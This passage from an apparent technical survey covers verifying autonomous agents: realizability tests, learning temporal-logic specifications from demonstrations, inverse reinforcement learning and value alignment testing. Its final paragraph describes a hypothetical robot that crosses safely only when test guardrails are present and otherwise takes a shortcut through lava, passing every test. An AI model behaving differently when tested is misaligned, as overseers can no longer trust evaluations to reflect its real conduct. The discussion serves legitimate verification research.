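A run satisfies both rules if an obstacle and a path never appear together. But the agent doesn't choose its percepts, and when an obstacle and a path do appear together, the rules require its last action to be two different actions. The rules are therefore unrealizable, which means that no agent can satisfy them for every possible behavior of its environment. The aircraft rules about turning right and turning left conflict in a similar way near an aerodrome.

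A realizability test treats the specification as a game. The environment chooses the percepts, the agent responds with actions, and the agent wins if the resulting run satisfies every rule. The specification is realizable if the agent has a strategy that always wins. A rule that requires foresight, such as "take an umbrella now if and only if it will rain later", can make the specification unrealizable.

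Realizability tests can find conflicts that model checking misses. If the environment model never included an obstacle and a path together, the robot could satisfy both properties, and the conflict would first appear on the road. However, the time these tests need can grow doubly exponentially with the specification's length, so practical tools often accept only certain kinds of formula. One of them, RATSY, lets the specification's writer play the game between system and environment interactively, which can help show where the rules conflict.

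### Helping people to judge the formulas

A specification can be consistent and still be wrong, so somebody has to compare it with the intent. Tools for structured English help by limiting the ways people can express a requirement. NASA's FRET, which *Safe-ROS* uses, has separate fields for when the requirement applies, the condition that triggers it, the component responsible, the timing and the response. A writer might enter "when too_close, the robot shall immediately satisfy stopped", and FRET would produce the formula. The writer has to think about timing but no longer has to place each `□`, which is a common source of mistakes. FRET can't check whether `stopped` is the right concept, or prevent later changes such as the one from "immediately" to "eventually" in *Safe-ROS*.

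Other tools extract formulas from ordinary documents. Rozier warns that these documents contain unstated assumptions, slang and a mixture of general and detailed statements, and that it is hard to measure how closely the extracted formulas match what the designers intended. Rozier still considers it an open question whether structured English works better.

Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating verified formulas back into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can compare them with the requirements. This could reveal that a formula applies only to the first state of a run. It would be less useful for detecting a misleading name, because `B safe` would become "the robot believes it is safe" whatever `safe` means in the program. The capture-the-flag experiments suggest that even a good translation may not be enough.

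Example runs are easier to review, because the reader only has to decide whether a particular behaviour is acceptable. A model checker can produce them in the same way as it tests satisfiability, and the engineer can add conditions to get unusual ones. For the emergency-stop property `□(B too_close → ◇B stopped)`, the engineer could request a run in which the robot stays too close for 100 states before it believes it has stopped. A safety inspector who saw this run would probably ask for a deadline, but the engineer first has to think of requesting the run.

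Luckcuck and colleagues also propose letting an inspector question the agent. The inspector might ask why the rover can't go to a waypoint beside a drum of nuclear waste. The agent would work through the instruction without moving and answer that the waypoint is closer to the drum than the rules allow. If the agent found nothing to prevent the trip, the inspector would have discovered a missing rule without reading a formula. They had not yet built this feature, which requires changes to the agent's reasoning cycle.

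### Comparing a model, a simulation and an experiment

Another way to find a wrong requirement is to write it in several forms, check each one and compare the results. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, did this with a robot that picks up an object and hands it to a person. The robot should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers checked this with the PRISM model checker, in a physical simulation that ran the robot's real control code, and in an experiment with ten volunteers. When two results disagreed, the researchers considered that the fault might be in either model of the system, in either version of the requirement or in the tools.

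They began with the requirement that at least 95% of handovers should succeed, or 60% for a research prototype.

| Stage | Successful handovers | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM model with guessed sensor reliability | Almost 100% | |
| Simulation | 80 of 100 | The robot can drop the object, which the PRISM model left out |
| Experiment | 88 of 100 | The simulated robot dropped the object too often, and the real sensors failed in ways the simulation had not reproduced |
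| Corrected simulation | 439 of 500 (87.8%) | The control code can crash |
| Corrected PRISM model | 88.0% | The original model gave the sensors too many chances |

For the last correction, Webster and colleagues first put the measured sensor failure rates into the PRISM model. The result stayed at almost 100% because the modelled robot could keep taking readings until all three sensors were right. The measured rates were for whole handovers, not single readings. When they allowed only one reading per sensor, the result fell to 0.929 × 0.969, or 90.0%. Adding the 2% chance of dropping the object and the 0.2% chance of a crash lowered it to 88.0%.

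The researchers had adjusted both models using the experiment's failure rates, so this close agreement shows that the failures they knew about account for the result, but not that three independent methods produced the same number. With only 100 trials, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. That whole range is still below the 95% target, so the robot probably misses it.

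The disagreements between simulation and experiment are more useful for checking a specification. Another requirement was that the robot shall hand over the object if the human is ready. The robot met this requirement in all 446 simulated tests that triggered it, but in only 88 of 98 experimental ones. The simulation's version of the requirement counted the human as ready only when the sensors reported it. If a sensor wrongly reported that the human was not ready, the requirement did not apply, and the robot could not fail it. Webster and colleagues found this mistake only because people in the experiment had judged readiness by watching the volunteers.

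The simulation also counted how often each requirement's condition arose, which guards against treating a requirement as met when it was never tested. One requirement limited the speed of the robot's hand within 10 centimetres of a person. The hand never came that close in 500 simulations, so they gave no result for this requirement. In the experiment, 90 tests triggered the limit, and the robot obeyed it in all of them. However, the volunteers were always ready, so the experiment never tested whether the robot would hold on to the object if they were not.

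If everyone starts from the same misunderstanding, all three methods can agree and still be wrong. Webster and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that their model counts a handover as successful once the robot lets go, even though the person may then drop the object. Building three versions is also a lot of work, and this was a deliberately simple task.

Testing a BDI agent in simulation often means rewriting it for the simulator. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that runs the same agent code in simulation and in operation, so differences in behaviour can't come from having two versions of the program. Tests with simulated drones showed that it still matters how finely the simulation divides the agent's reasoning cycle. If it treats the whole cycle as one event, nothing can change between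 perceiving and acting, and the simulation may hide faults that a finer one reveals.

### What the vacuum cleaner would pass

The automatic tests would find little wrong with a requirement that a vacuum cleaner keep collecting dirt, `□◇A collect`. The formula is neither contradictory nor trivially true, since only some runs satisfy it. It is realizable because a robot that can dump its dirt can always satisfy it. It doesn't pass vacuously, because replacing `A collect` with `false` makes it fail. Deleting the plan for dumping dirt would also make it fail once the floor was clean, so a coverage test would count dumping as necessary to satisfy the specification.

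Checks for satisfiability, realizability and inherent vacuity examine only the specification, while the other vacuity tests and coverage checks compare it with the program. None of them uses information about what people want. Only human judgement can show that the specification differs from the intent. For example, a person who watched the robot empty its dirt onto a clean floor would object immediately.

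## Learning a specification from examples of behaviour

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to state the rule behind it. A hospital porter could show a delivery robot how to move through a ward but might struggle to say exactly when it should slow down. Software can try to infer the rule from recorded runs and express it as a formula that a model checker can use. But many formulas usually fit the same recordings, so choosing among them requires some other criterion.

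Neider and Gavran (2018) define the basic task in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*. The learner receives positive examples, which are runs that people accept, and negative examples, which are runs they reject. A formula is consistent with the examples if every positive example satisfies it and every negative example violates it. Demonstrations supply the positive examples. Negative examples can be harder to get because, as Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) point out in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, it may be unsafe to ask somebody to crash into an obstacle.

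### Three facts and 64 rules

Suppose the porter's recordings contain three facts: whether the porter is carrying a load, whether a person is nearby, and whether the porter is moving slowly. The porter takes loads slowly through a crowded ward and returns quickly, with no load, along an empty corridor. In every recorded state, therefore, either all three facts hold or none does. At least three sensible rules fit:

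- Slow when carrying: `□(carrying → slow)`
- Slow near people: `□(near_person → slow)`
- Slow when both: `□((carrying ∧ near_person) → slow)`

They disagree only about situations that the porter never demonstrated.

| Situation | Speed | Demonstrated? | Slow when carrying | Slow near people | Slow when both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load, person nearby | Slow | Yes | Permits | Permits | Permits |
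| Load, person nearby | Fast | No | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Load, nobody nearby | Slow | No | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Load, nobody nearby | Fast | No | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| No load, person nearby | Slow | No | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| No load, person nearby | Fast | No | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
| No load, nobody nearby | Slow | No | Permits | Permits | Permits |
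| No load, nobody nearby | Fast | Yes | Permits | Permits | Permits |

Many other rules fit too. A rule that some condition on these facts always holds amounts to a list of permitted combinations. Each of the eight combinations can be permitted or forbidden, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The demonstrations show that two combinations are permitted and leave the other six open, so 2⁶ = 64 rules are consistent with them.

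The choice among these rules matters. Suppose the learner returns "slow when carrying", and the program slows the robot only when it has a load. The program passes the check, but the robot speeds past a person on its way back without a load, which may be what the porter was slowing down to avoid.

Each further combination that somebody labels as permitted or forbidden halves the number of remaining rules, so six labels would leave only one. A rejected run may reveal less, because it shows only that something in it was wrong. If the run contains two combinations whose status is still unknown, the rejection rules out only the quarter of the rules that permit both.

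### The limits of positive examples

Further demonstrations can only show that more combinations are permitted. They can never rule out the rule that permits everything.

A learner could avoid that rule by always choosing the strictest one that fits. With three facts, this works once the demonstrations have included every permitted combination. Until then, the learner forbids some behaviour that nobody objects to. The strictest rule that fits the porter's recordings permits only the two combinations in them, so a robot with no load would break it as soon as a person walked up.

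If the robot controls only its speed, 28 of the 64 rules are unrealizable in this way. In each of the two situations that the porter never demonstrated, three of the four ways to label the two speeds leave the robot at least one permitted speed. The other two open combinations can have either label, because the robot already has a permitted speed in those situations. The robot could therefore follow 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 of the rules, and a realizability test would eliminate the rest.

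E. Mark Gold proved in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) that when there are infinitely many candidate rules, even an unlimited supply of positive examples may not be enough to identify the right one. His learner makes a new guess after each example and succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right rule.

For instance, suppose the candidate rules are "deliver eventually" and "deliver within n steps" for every number n. A teacher shows deliveries that take one step until the learner guesses "deliver within one step", then adds deliveries that take two steps until it guesses "deliver within two steps", and so on. A learner that can learn every deadline has to keep changing its guess forever. But the examples as a whole include deliveries of every length, so the correct rule is "deliver eventually", and the learner never settles on it. Therefore, no learner can learn all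 these rules from positive examples alone. Negative examples remove the obstacle, because one delivery rejected as late rules out "deliver eventually".

### How learners choose among rules that fit

Neider and Gavran's learner finds a shortest formula consistent with the examples. It represents an unknown formula with n parts as a graph with n nodes. Yes-or-no variables record which fact or operator each node contains, how the nodes connect, and whether each part is true at each position in each example. Constraints require the formula to be true at the start of every positive example and false at the start of every negative one. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy such constraints, searches for a solution. If there is none, the learner tries n + 1, so the first formula it finds is as short as possible.

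Without the preference for short formulas, the task would be easy but useless, because a long formula could simply list the differences between the good and bad examples. But several formulas may tie for shortest, and the shortest may leave out something important. Suppose the porter's examples are three runs in which nothing changes. In one good run all three facts hold, in the other none does, and in the bad run the porter moves fast with a load near a person. Two of the shortest consistent formulas are `carrying → slow` and `near_person → slow`. Both lack a `□`, so they apply only to the first state. Only a run that starts well and goes wrong later can show that the `□` is needed.

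Neider and Gavran tested the method on 192 sets of artificial examples, with ten states in each example. It often timed out on sets with more than about 2,000 states in total, or about 200 examples. A second method learns short formulas from small subsets and combines them in a decision tree. With its default settings it finished every set, taking 21 seconds on average, but its formulas averaged 1.41 times as long.

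Finding a shortest formula is hard in general. Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, proved this for restricted versions of LTL. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023), in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*, extended the result to full LTL by showing how to turn any SAT problem into a learning problem. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) notes that methods like Neider and Gavran's take exponential time in the worst case, which is unavoidable unless P = NP, and most computer scientists doubt that P = NP. Researchers are still looking for methods that are fast in practice. For example, *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) learns formulas about finite runs by combining simpler formulas that each separate some of the good runs from the bad. Faster computation does not make the examples more informative,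 so the porter's recordings would still fit 64 rules.

Other learners are biased towards strict rules, which lets them work from demonstrations alone. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues build formulas from three kinds of part: something always holds, something eventually happens, or one thing happens before another. The user lists the candidate parts, and the learner estimates the probability of each combination. Each demonstration that satisfies a formula doubles the formula's weight once for each part in the formula. If five demonstrations satisfy both "slow when carrying" and "slow near people", a formula with both parts gains 2⁵ = 32 times as much weight as a formula with only one. The reasoning is that people who did not have to follow a rule would probably have broken it at some point.

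This preference can lead a learner to treat habits as rules. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), Shah and colleagues recorded 71 demonstrations of people laying a dinner table. The true rules set an order for the two plates and the bowl. Under one set of starting assumptions, the true formula was always among the learner's five best guesses. Under another, the best formula from all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to come before the spoon. Four demonstrations broke this rule, but the researchers had designed the learner to let each violation cancel only four successes. The violations cancelled 16 of the 67 successes, so the learner kept the rule.

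*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) favours rules that are hard to satisfy by chance. If random actions satisfy a rule with probability r, and all n demonstrations satisfy it, its score is (1/r)ⁿ. A rule that permits everything has r = 1, so it scores 1 however many demonstrations there are. With five demonstrations, a rule that random actions satisfy half the time scores 32, and one that they satisfy a tenth of the time scores 100,000.

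In their example, a robot on a grid had to learn not to recharge while wet. From five demonstrations and 930 candidate rules, the learner found exactly the right rule in about 95 seconds. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduced the time needed to learn from long demonstrations. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) allowed infinitely many candidates and still identified a task from one or two demonstrations.

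Success with so few examples depends on a suitable set of candidates and a good model of the demonstrator. If the candidates included all 64 rules for the porter's robot, and random behaviour produced the eight combinations equally often, the rule that permits only the two demonstrated combinations would score highest. A robot with no load breaks that rule whenever somebody walks up.

Chou and colleagues use the demonstrator's effort as evidence. They assume that people do not put in much more effort than the task requires, for example that a demonstration takes at most 70% more effort than the best permitted path. The learner proposes a formula and looks for a path that satisfies it and takes less than the demonstration's effort divided by 1.7. If it finds one, the true rule must forbid that path, since otherwise the demonstration would have exceeded the 70% limit. The learner then uses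 the path as a negative example, which nobody had to perform, and proposes another formula.

Moving slowly takes the porter longer, so seeing it move slowly with a load near a person suggests that moving fast in that situation is forbidden. This leaves 32 of the 64 candidate rules. "Slow when carrying", "slow near people" and "slow when both" are all still among them, because each forbids moving fast in that situation.

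A similar gap appeared in one of Chou and colleagues' tests, where a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. From one demonstration, the learner missed the rule that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because the optimal route passed it first anyway. It learned the rule after a second demonstration, on a floor plan where the robot had to double back to the coffee machine. In another test, two human demonstrations were enough for the learner to recover the full rule for a robot arm serving a drink. Both demonstrations crossed a particular region, but the learner did not treat this as a requirement, because crossing it did not make the route any less optimal.

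### Errors in the recordings

All these methods can fail if the recordings contain errors. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for sensor faults by grouping each recording with every run that differs from it in at most a fixed number of facts. The formula has to fit at least one run in each group, except for a small fraction of groups that the learner may get wrong.

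They tested the method on an air-conditioning system with this rule:

`□((hot ∧ occupied) → ○ac_on)`

If the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on in the next state. In three of four tests with corrupted recordings, the learner returned this formula instead:

`□(ac_on → occupied)`

Fahim and colleagues acknowledge that this reverses the relationship, but they consider their formulas closer to the intended behaviour than those of an earlier method. But the formula would be a poor specification. A controller that never turned on the air conditioning would satisfy it, however hot the room became, and a correct controller could violate it if the last person left just as the air conditioning came on.

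Their method did not recover the exact original formula in any of its ten published tests, and they describe the results as preliminary. In one test it learned `¬x` instead of `□¬x`, leaving out the "always", as the students in Greenman and colleagues' study often did.

### When the program comes from the same examples

A learned specification is less useful as a check if the program was based on the same examples. Suppose a programmer writes the robot's plans after watching recordings of the porter, and a learner derives the formula from the same recordings. Both the plans and the formula depend on guesses about what the porter would do in situations the recordings don't show. If the program satisfies the formula, the guesses are compatible, but both may be wrong.

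To see how much evidence a pass provides, suppose the programmer and the learner each choose one of the three sensible rules. The program slows down only when the programmer's rule requires it, and the environment model includes every combination of loads and people.

| Program | Checked against "slow when carrying" | Checked against "slow near people" | Checked against "slow when both" |
|---|---|---|---|
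| Slows only when carrying | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Slows only near people | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Slows only when both | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Suppose the porter's rule is "slow near people", so only the program in the second row is right. If the programmer and the learner choose independently and at random, the program has a one in three chance of being right before the check. Five of the nine pairs pass, and the program is right in two of those five, so a pass raises the chance only to 40%. If the two always make the same choice, every check passes and the chance stays at one in three. If the formula were correct, only the right program would pass.

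The result is worse if engineers also base the environment model on the recordings. The model would then contain people only when the robot is carrying a load. The three rules differ only in situations that this model leaves out, so all nine pairs would pass.

This is a case of De Millo and colleagues' objection that a proof has little value unless the specification and the program have independent origins. The objection does not apply when engineers use a learned formula as a clue rather than as a standard that the system must meet. For example, Neider and Gavran used their learner to explain why computers in a network sometimes chose different leaders. From 20 bad schedules and 20 good ones, it found that in the bad ones the first computer committed to a leader before it received a message from the second.

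A failed check can also be informative. If the program slows the robot only when it is carrying a load, and the formula requires it to slow near people, the counterexample shows an unloaded robot driving fast past a person. The porter can judge whether this is acceptable, which the recordings do not settle.

### Evidence from outside the examples

One way to test a learned formula is on examples the learner has not seen. Shah and colleagues did this with 24 simulated air-combat exercises. An expert had judged whether each exercise met three objectives: gaining air superiority, destroying a target, and losing no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well the formulas matched the expert's judgements. A perfect score is 1.

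| Objective | Formula learned from and tested on all 24 exercises | Formula tested on exercises it was not learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Target destroyed | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Limited losses | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The first column greatly overstates how well the formulas judge new exercises. The formulas still did better than neural networks trained on the same data, which scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on exercises held back from training.

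Held-out examples help only if they differ from the others in a way that eliminates some of the candidate rules. More recordings of the same porter on the same route would satisfy all 64 rules. A recording from another ward, where people walk through the empty corridor, could eliminate many of them, as the second floor plan did for the coffee robot.

A more direct method is to ask a person about the cases where the remaining rules give different results. Two questions can separate the porter's three rules. May the robot move fast with a load when nobody is near, and may it move fast past a person when it has no load? If the porter says no to both, none of the three rules is right, and the robot should slow down in either situation. The porter can answer without anyone acting out the dangerous case. Neider and Gavran's learner can already supply several formulas that fit the same examples,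 and a model checker could then find a run that satisfies one formula but not another.

The number of questions can grow quickly. If the rule could be any condition on ten yes-or-no facts, the person might have to label all 1,024 combinations. A learner can ask far fewer questions if it considers only certain kinds of rule, but then it may exclude the right one. The person can also answer wrongly. Still, each answer is new evidence about a situation the demonstrations left out.

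People can also read the learned formula and reject it, which is harder to do with a neural network. The formula for limited losses in the air-combat exercises required the friendly side to release its weapons and shoot down most of the enemy aircraft. Neither is necessary for keeping losses low, but both often happened in exercises that met the objective. Shah and colleagues noticed the surplus requirements by reading the formula. Somebody who read that air conditioning implies an occupied room would probably notice that the rule was backwards. But in the fourth air-conditioning test, the learner returned this:

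`((◇occupied U ac_on) → ac_on) → □ac_on`

Few people could say what behaviour this permits. The capture-the-flag experiments suggest that even in short formulas, missing requirements are harder to spot than surplus ones. For example, a reader sees nothing wrong with "slow when carrying" unless they think of a person near a robot that is carrying nothing.

People who know part of the rule can write that part themselves. *Specification sketching for Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) describes a method in which the user writes a formula with gaps and a SAT solver uses examples to fill them. The porter's supervisor might write `□(? → slow)`, which guarantees the "always" and the direction of the arrow, but either `carrying` or `near_person` would still fit the gap.

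A stronger safeguard is to write the safety limits by hand and learn only the rest. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' robot already had a rule that it must avoid lava and eventually recharge. The researchers required it to satisfy both this rule and the learned rule about water, so a mistake in the learned rule could not make it acceptable to enter the lava. They contrast this with a learned reward function, which assigned scores to the squares. When they removed one charging tile from the grid, the path with the highest total score went through the lava.

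For the hospital robot, the supervisor could write `□(near_person → slow)` by hand and have the learner infer delivery routes from the porter's recordings. This works only if somebody can state the limit, but short prohibitions are often easier to state than a whole task. An error in the learned part could still send the robot on useless journeys or require something that the limit forbids. Satisfiability and realizability tests can detect a conflict with the limit, but not an error that only causes useless journeys.

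## Testing an agent against values that nobody has written down

A person who cannot state a rule may still be able to test an agent. In 2021, Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum proposed value alignment verification, which aims to give people a "driver's test" for any agent that uses as few questions as possible. It compares the agent with a reward function, a numerical score that represents what the person values, rather than with a temporal formula inferred from demonstrations.

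### What the test has to establish

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value in a state is the total reward it earns on average from there on, scored by the person's reward function. Brown and colleagues count a policy π as aligned within ε if its value falls short of the best possible value, V*, by at most ε in every state:

`V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s`

Exact alignment means that ε is zero.

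Suppose a hospital robot reaches three junctions on different trips, and at each it chooses between a short route past one person and a longer route past nobody. Its supervisor's reward function assigns −1 to each minute and −5 to each person the robot passes closely. The robot's own reward function assigns −a and −b instead.

| Junction | Short route | Long route | Supervisor's scores | Supervisor's choice | The robot prefers the same route if |
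|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 minutes, 1 person | 4 minutes | −7 and −4 | Long | b > 2a |
| B | 1 minute, 1 person | 7 minutes | −6 and −7 | Short | b < 6a |
| C | 2 minutes, 1 person | 3 minutes | −7 and −3 | Long | b > a |

A robot that goes wrong only at B loses one point, so it is aligned within 1, but one that goes wrong at A loses three.

### Why behaviour does not reveal a reward function

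Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), identified its central difficulty: many reward functions make the same policy optimal. The extreme case is the reward function that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because all actions earn the same reward.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the causes of this ambiguity. Some of it comes only from the choice of scale and zero point, since doubling both a and b, or adding the same reward to every state, changes none of the robot's choices. The paper removes these differences by rescaling each reward function so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

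Other ambiguity arises because the robot never faces a choice that would distinguish one set of values from another. A robot with b = 3a and one with b = 5a behave identically at all three junctions. They would choose differently at a junction D, where the short route takes one minute and passes one person, and the long route takes five minutes. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design the environments needs only a small, logarithmic number of them to remove this kind of ambiguity, although no series of experiments can rule out a constant reward.

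*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how strongly a policy indicates that an agent is pursuing a goal. In one small experiment, the goal was a region four squares long, and the optimal policy always headed for the same nearer part of it. The policy scored 18.9 for the real goal but 35.4 when the method could select the best-fitting goal, because a goal of only the nearer squares explained the behaviour more precisely.

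Random mistakes can help reveal what an agent values if it still chooses better actions more often, because the frequencies then indicate how much better it scores them. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a formula for all the reward functions that fit such an agent. In a single choice between two actions, an agent of this kind that picks one 90% of the time must score it ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, higher than the other. The zero reward no longer fits, because an indifferent agent would pick each action half the time. The overall level of the scores remains unknown, and over longer runs one can still shift reward between earlier and later states without changing the policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies which changes of this sort leave the optimal policies unchanged.

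Some researchers therefore estimate the whole set of reward functions that fit the observed behavior instead of picking one. This takes a lot of data. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) proved a lower bound on the number of samples needed that grows with the cube of the run length and the inverse square of the permitted error.

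### The rewards that fit and the rewards that are safe

Brown and colleagues only need to know whether the agent's reward function belongs to the right set, not exactly what it is. Two sets are easy to confuse here.

The consistent set contains every reward function for which the observed policy is optimal. For a robot that chooses correctly at all three junctions, these are the functions with 2a ≤ b ≤ 6a. The set includes a = b = 0 and b = 2a. The second makes the robot indifferent at A, so although it took the long route this time, it might take the short one next time.

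The aligned set contains only the reward functions for which the person would accept every optimal policy. Here, those are the functions with 2a < b < 6a. Changing ≤ to < excludes robots that chose an acceptable policy by luck when an unacceptable one was also optimal under their reward function.

The main theorem requires the agent to be rational, meaning that it follows an optimal policy for its own reward function. The agent's and the person's reward functions must also be linear, meaning weighted sums of features such as minutes and people passed, and they must use the same features. Any one of four kinds of query is then enough to verify exact alignment.

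| Query | Example | Why it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reward weights | What are a and b? | The tester can check 2a < b < 6a directly |
| Its reward in chosen states | How does it score an empty minute, and a minute in which it passes somebody? | A few well-chosen states reveal the weights |
| Its best achievable values for states and actions | How much does it expect to earn from here, and from here by the short route? | Subtracting the value of what comes next from the value of an action leaves the immediate reward |
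| Its preferences between trajectories | Four empty minutes, or two minutes and one person? | Each answer gives one inequality |

The robot has to answer only the two preference questions from A and B. Together, b > 2a and b < 6a imply that a is positive, so b > a follows and the question from C is redundant. The test saves effort by leaving out such questions, because a large environment may have millions of states but only a few inequalities that matter.

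The condition about features is hard to meet. If the robot also values being near its charging station, it can answer the questions about minutes and people correctly and still take a bad route past the charger. The supervisor never thought of charging as a feature, so the test has no question about it.

### Why actions alone are not enough

Most agents cannot report their reward weights, so a tester can only put them in a state and see what they do. Suppose the robot takes the long route at A and the short one at B, both correctly. If its reward function is not zero, it must also act correctly at C. If the function is zero, the robot could act correctly or incorrectly at C, and its actions at A and B can't rule this out. Exact verification from actions alone therefore requires checking every state. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) points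 out that this is often impossible for tasks such as driving. In the thesis's evaluation of its own navigation software, people experienced the robot and then answered a questionnaire about its safety and social behaviour.

Brown and colleagues tried heuristic tests that take less work in a wide range of gridworlds, simulated grids in which an agent moves from square to square. One such test checks the agent only in critical states, where the best action is much better than the average one. An agent that acts optimally everywhere passes, but so can one that goes wrong in a state the test left out. If an agent goes wrong in 1% of states, a test of 100 states chosen at random has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of missing all of them, and a test of 300 has about a 5% chance. Critical states are a better choice than random ones when mistakes there do the most harm, but the tester has to know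 the person's reward function to find them.

They also tested approximate alignment in a simulated driving task, where positions and speeds vary continuously. Nobody can list every state, so they examined whether a limited set of comparisons between trajectories separates good drivers from bad ones well enough.

### Two environments for infinitely many

Brown and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, two specially built environments are enough to test an agent for an infinite family of other environments. All the environments must share the same states and reward function, and the agent must be rational in each. The tester must also be able to build any transitions between states, however unnatural.

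Gambles show how this is possible. Suppose the person's rewards are scaled so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1, and some other state scores 0.6. One test environment lets the agent either stay in that state forever or accept a gamble, which takes it permanently to the best state with probability 0.59 and otherwise to the worst. The person would stay in this environment but gamble in the other, where the probability is 0.61. If the agent strictly prefers the same choices, it must score the state between 0.59 and 0.61.

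Each environment can offer such a choice in every state at once, so the two environments together determine the whole reward function to within 0.01. If each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 10%, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of a best possible total of 10 in any environment with these states.

The test uses only two environments, but with 1,000 states the tester still has to look at about 2,000 choices. An agent with zero reward could make all of them correctly by chance, so the tester has to assume that the agent is not indifferent. Nobody can build a corridor in a hospital that leads to the best or worst state with a chosen probability, though a simulator could include one.

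### When the person's values are implicit

So far the supervisor has known that passing one person counts as much as five minutes. A supervisor who doesn't know this can still answer the questions from A and B, and those answers place the true ratio between 2 and 6. A robot that gives the same answers has a ratio in the same range. This is enough for a building with only junctions A, B and C, but not for one that also has D. If the supervisor's ratio is 5 and the robot's is 3, they agree at the first three junctions and disagree at D. When values are implicit, the test can cover only the distinctions that the person's answers have made.

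People also make mistakes. If each answer independently has a 95% chance of being right, all the answers in a set of 20 will be right only about 36% of the time. One wrong answer can cause a good agent to fail the test or a bad one to pass.

More assumptions can narrow down the person's reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) learns from several people, none of whom has to behave optimally. Many reward functions may still fit, so the method selects one that scores the demonstrators as far as possible above a policy known to be much worse, such as acting at random. It can also penalise reward functions that make actions nobody demonstrated look optimal. This penalty is a sensible precaution, but it has the same weakness as a learner that prefers strict temporal rules.

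Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over reward functions. They compared pairs of short texts, one from a language model trained to avoid toxic language and one from the same model before that training, to work out what the training had rewarded. They added the data in five rounds, and the distribution narrowed each time. Its predictions were less certain for texts unlike those in the data.

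The most useful test was to train the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive fragments that broke off abruptly. With the rewards from later rounds, it stayed fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as with the real reward. Inference in rounds had similar accuracy to single-round inference but produced a far narrower distribution, so accuracy alone would have been a poor guide.

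A narrow distribution can still be wrong. Bou and colleagues considered only rewards that are linear functions of fixed features, and more data will usually narrow the distribution within that family even if the true reward lies outside it. They could check the result because they had chosen the true reward themselves, an automatic toxicity classifier. With a person's unstated values, there is no known reward to check against. On the subtler task of judging helpfulness, the inferred reward picked the better of two texts about 73% of the time.

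### Do trained agents maximise their rewards?

All guarantees based on an agent's answers about its rewards hold only if the agent is rational. Suppose the hospital robot has the same weights as the supervisor, a = 1 and b = 5, but its policy is badly trained and takes the short route at A. The robot passes the test on its weights but still loses three points at the junction.

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure such failures. For each action the agent chooses, they subtract its value from that of the best action, assuming the best behaviour afterwards. The expected differences, added up over a run, equal the policy's shortfall from the best possible total. This shortfall is close to Brown and colleagues' ε, but it is averaged over starting states, whereas ε limits the shortfall in every state.

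Qian and colleagues then ask how much worse this gets between training and use. One part of their bound depends on how well the algorithm generalises from its training runs. The other grows with the difference between the two environments, and its term for changed transitions grows with the square of the run's length. They trained a standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, to drive a taxi and walk along a cliff in small grid worlds. As they had predicted, changing the environment made the agents less rational, while training on varied environments and using techniques that keep the learned function simple both helped. If agents on small grids depart from the assumption when their surroundings change, a tester can't rely on it for an agent on a road.

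An agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, imagines a robot that has to cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use do. A robot that crosses safely when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut through the lava passes every test, as does one that always crosses safely. More tests with guardrails can't distinguish the two, whether the first robot recognises the test or merely depends on the guardrails.

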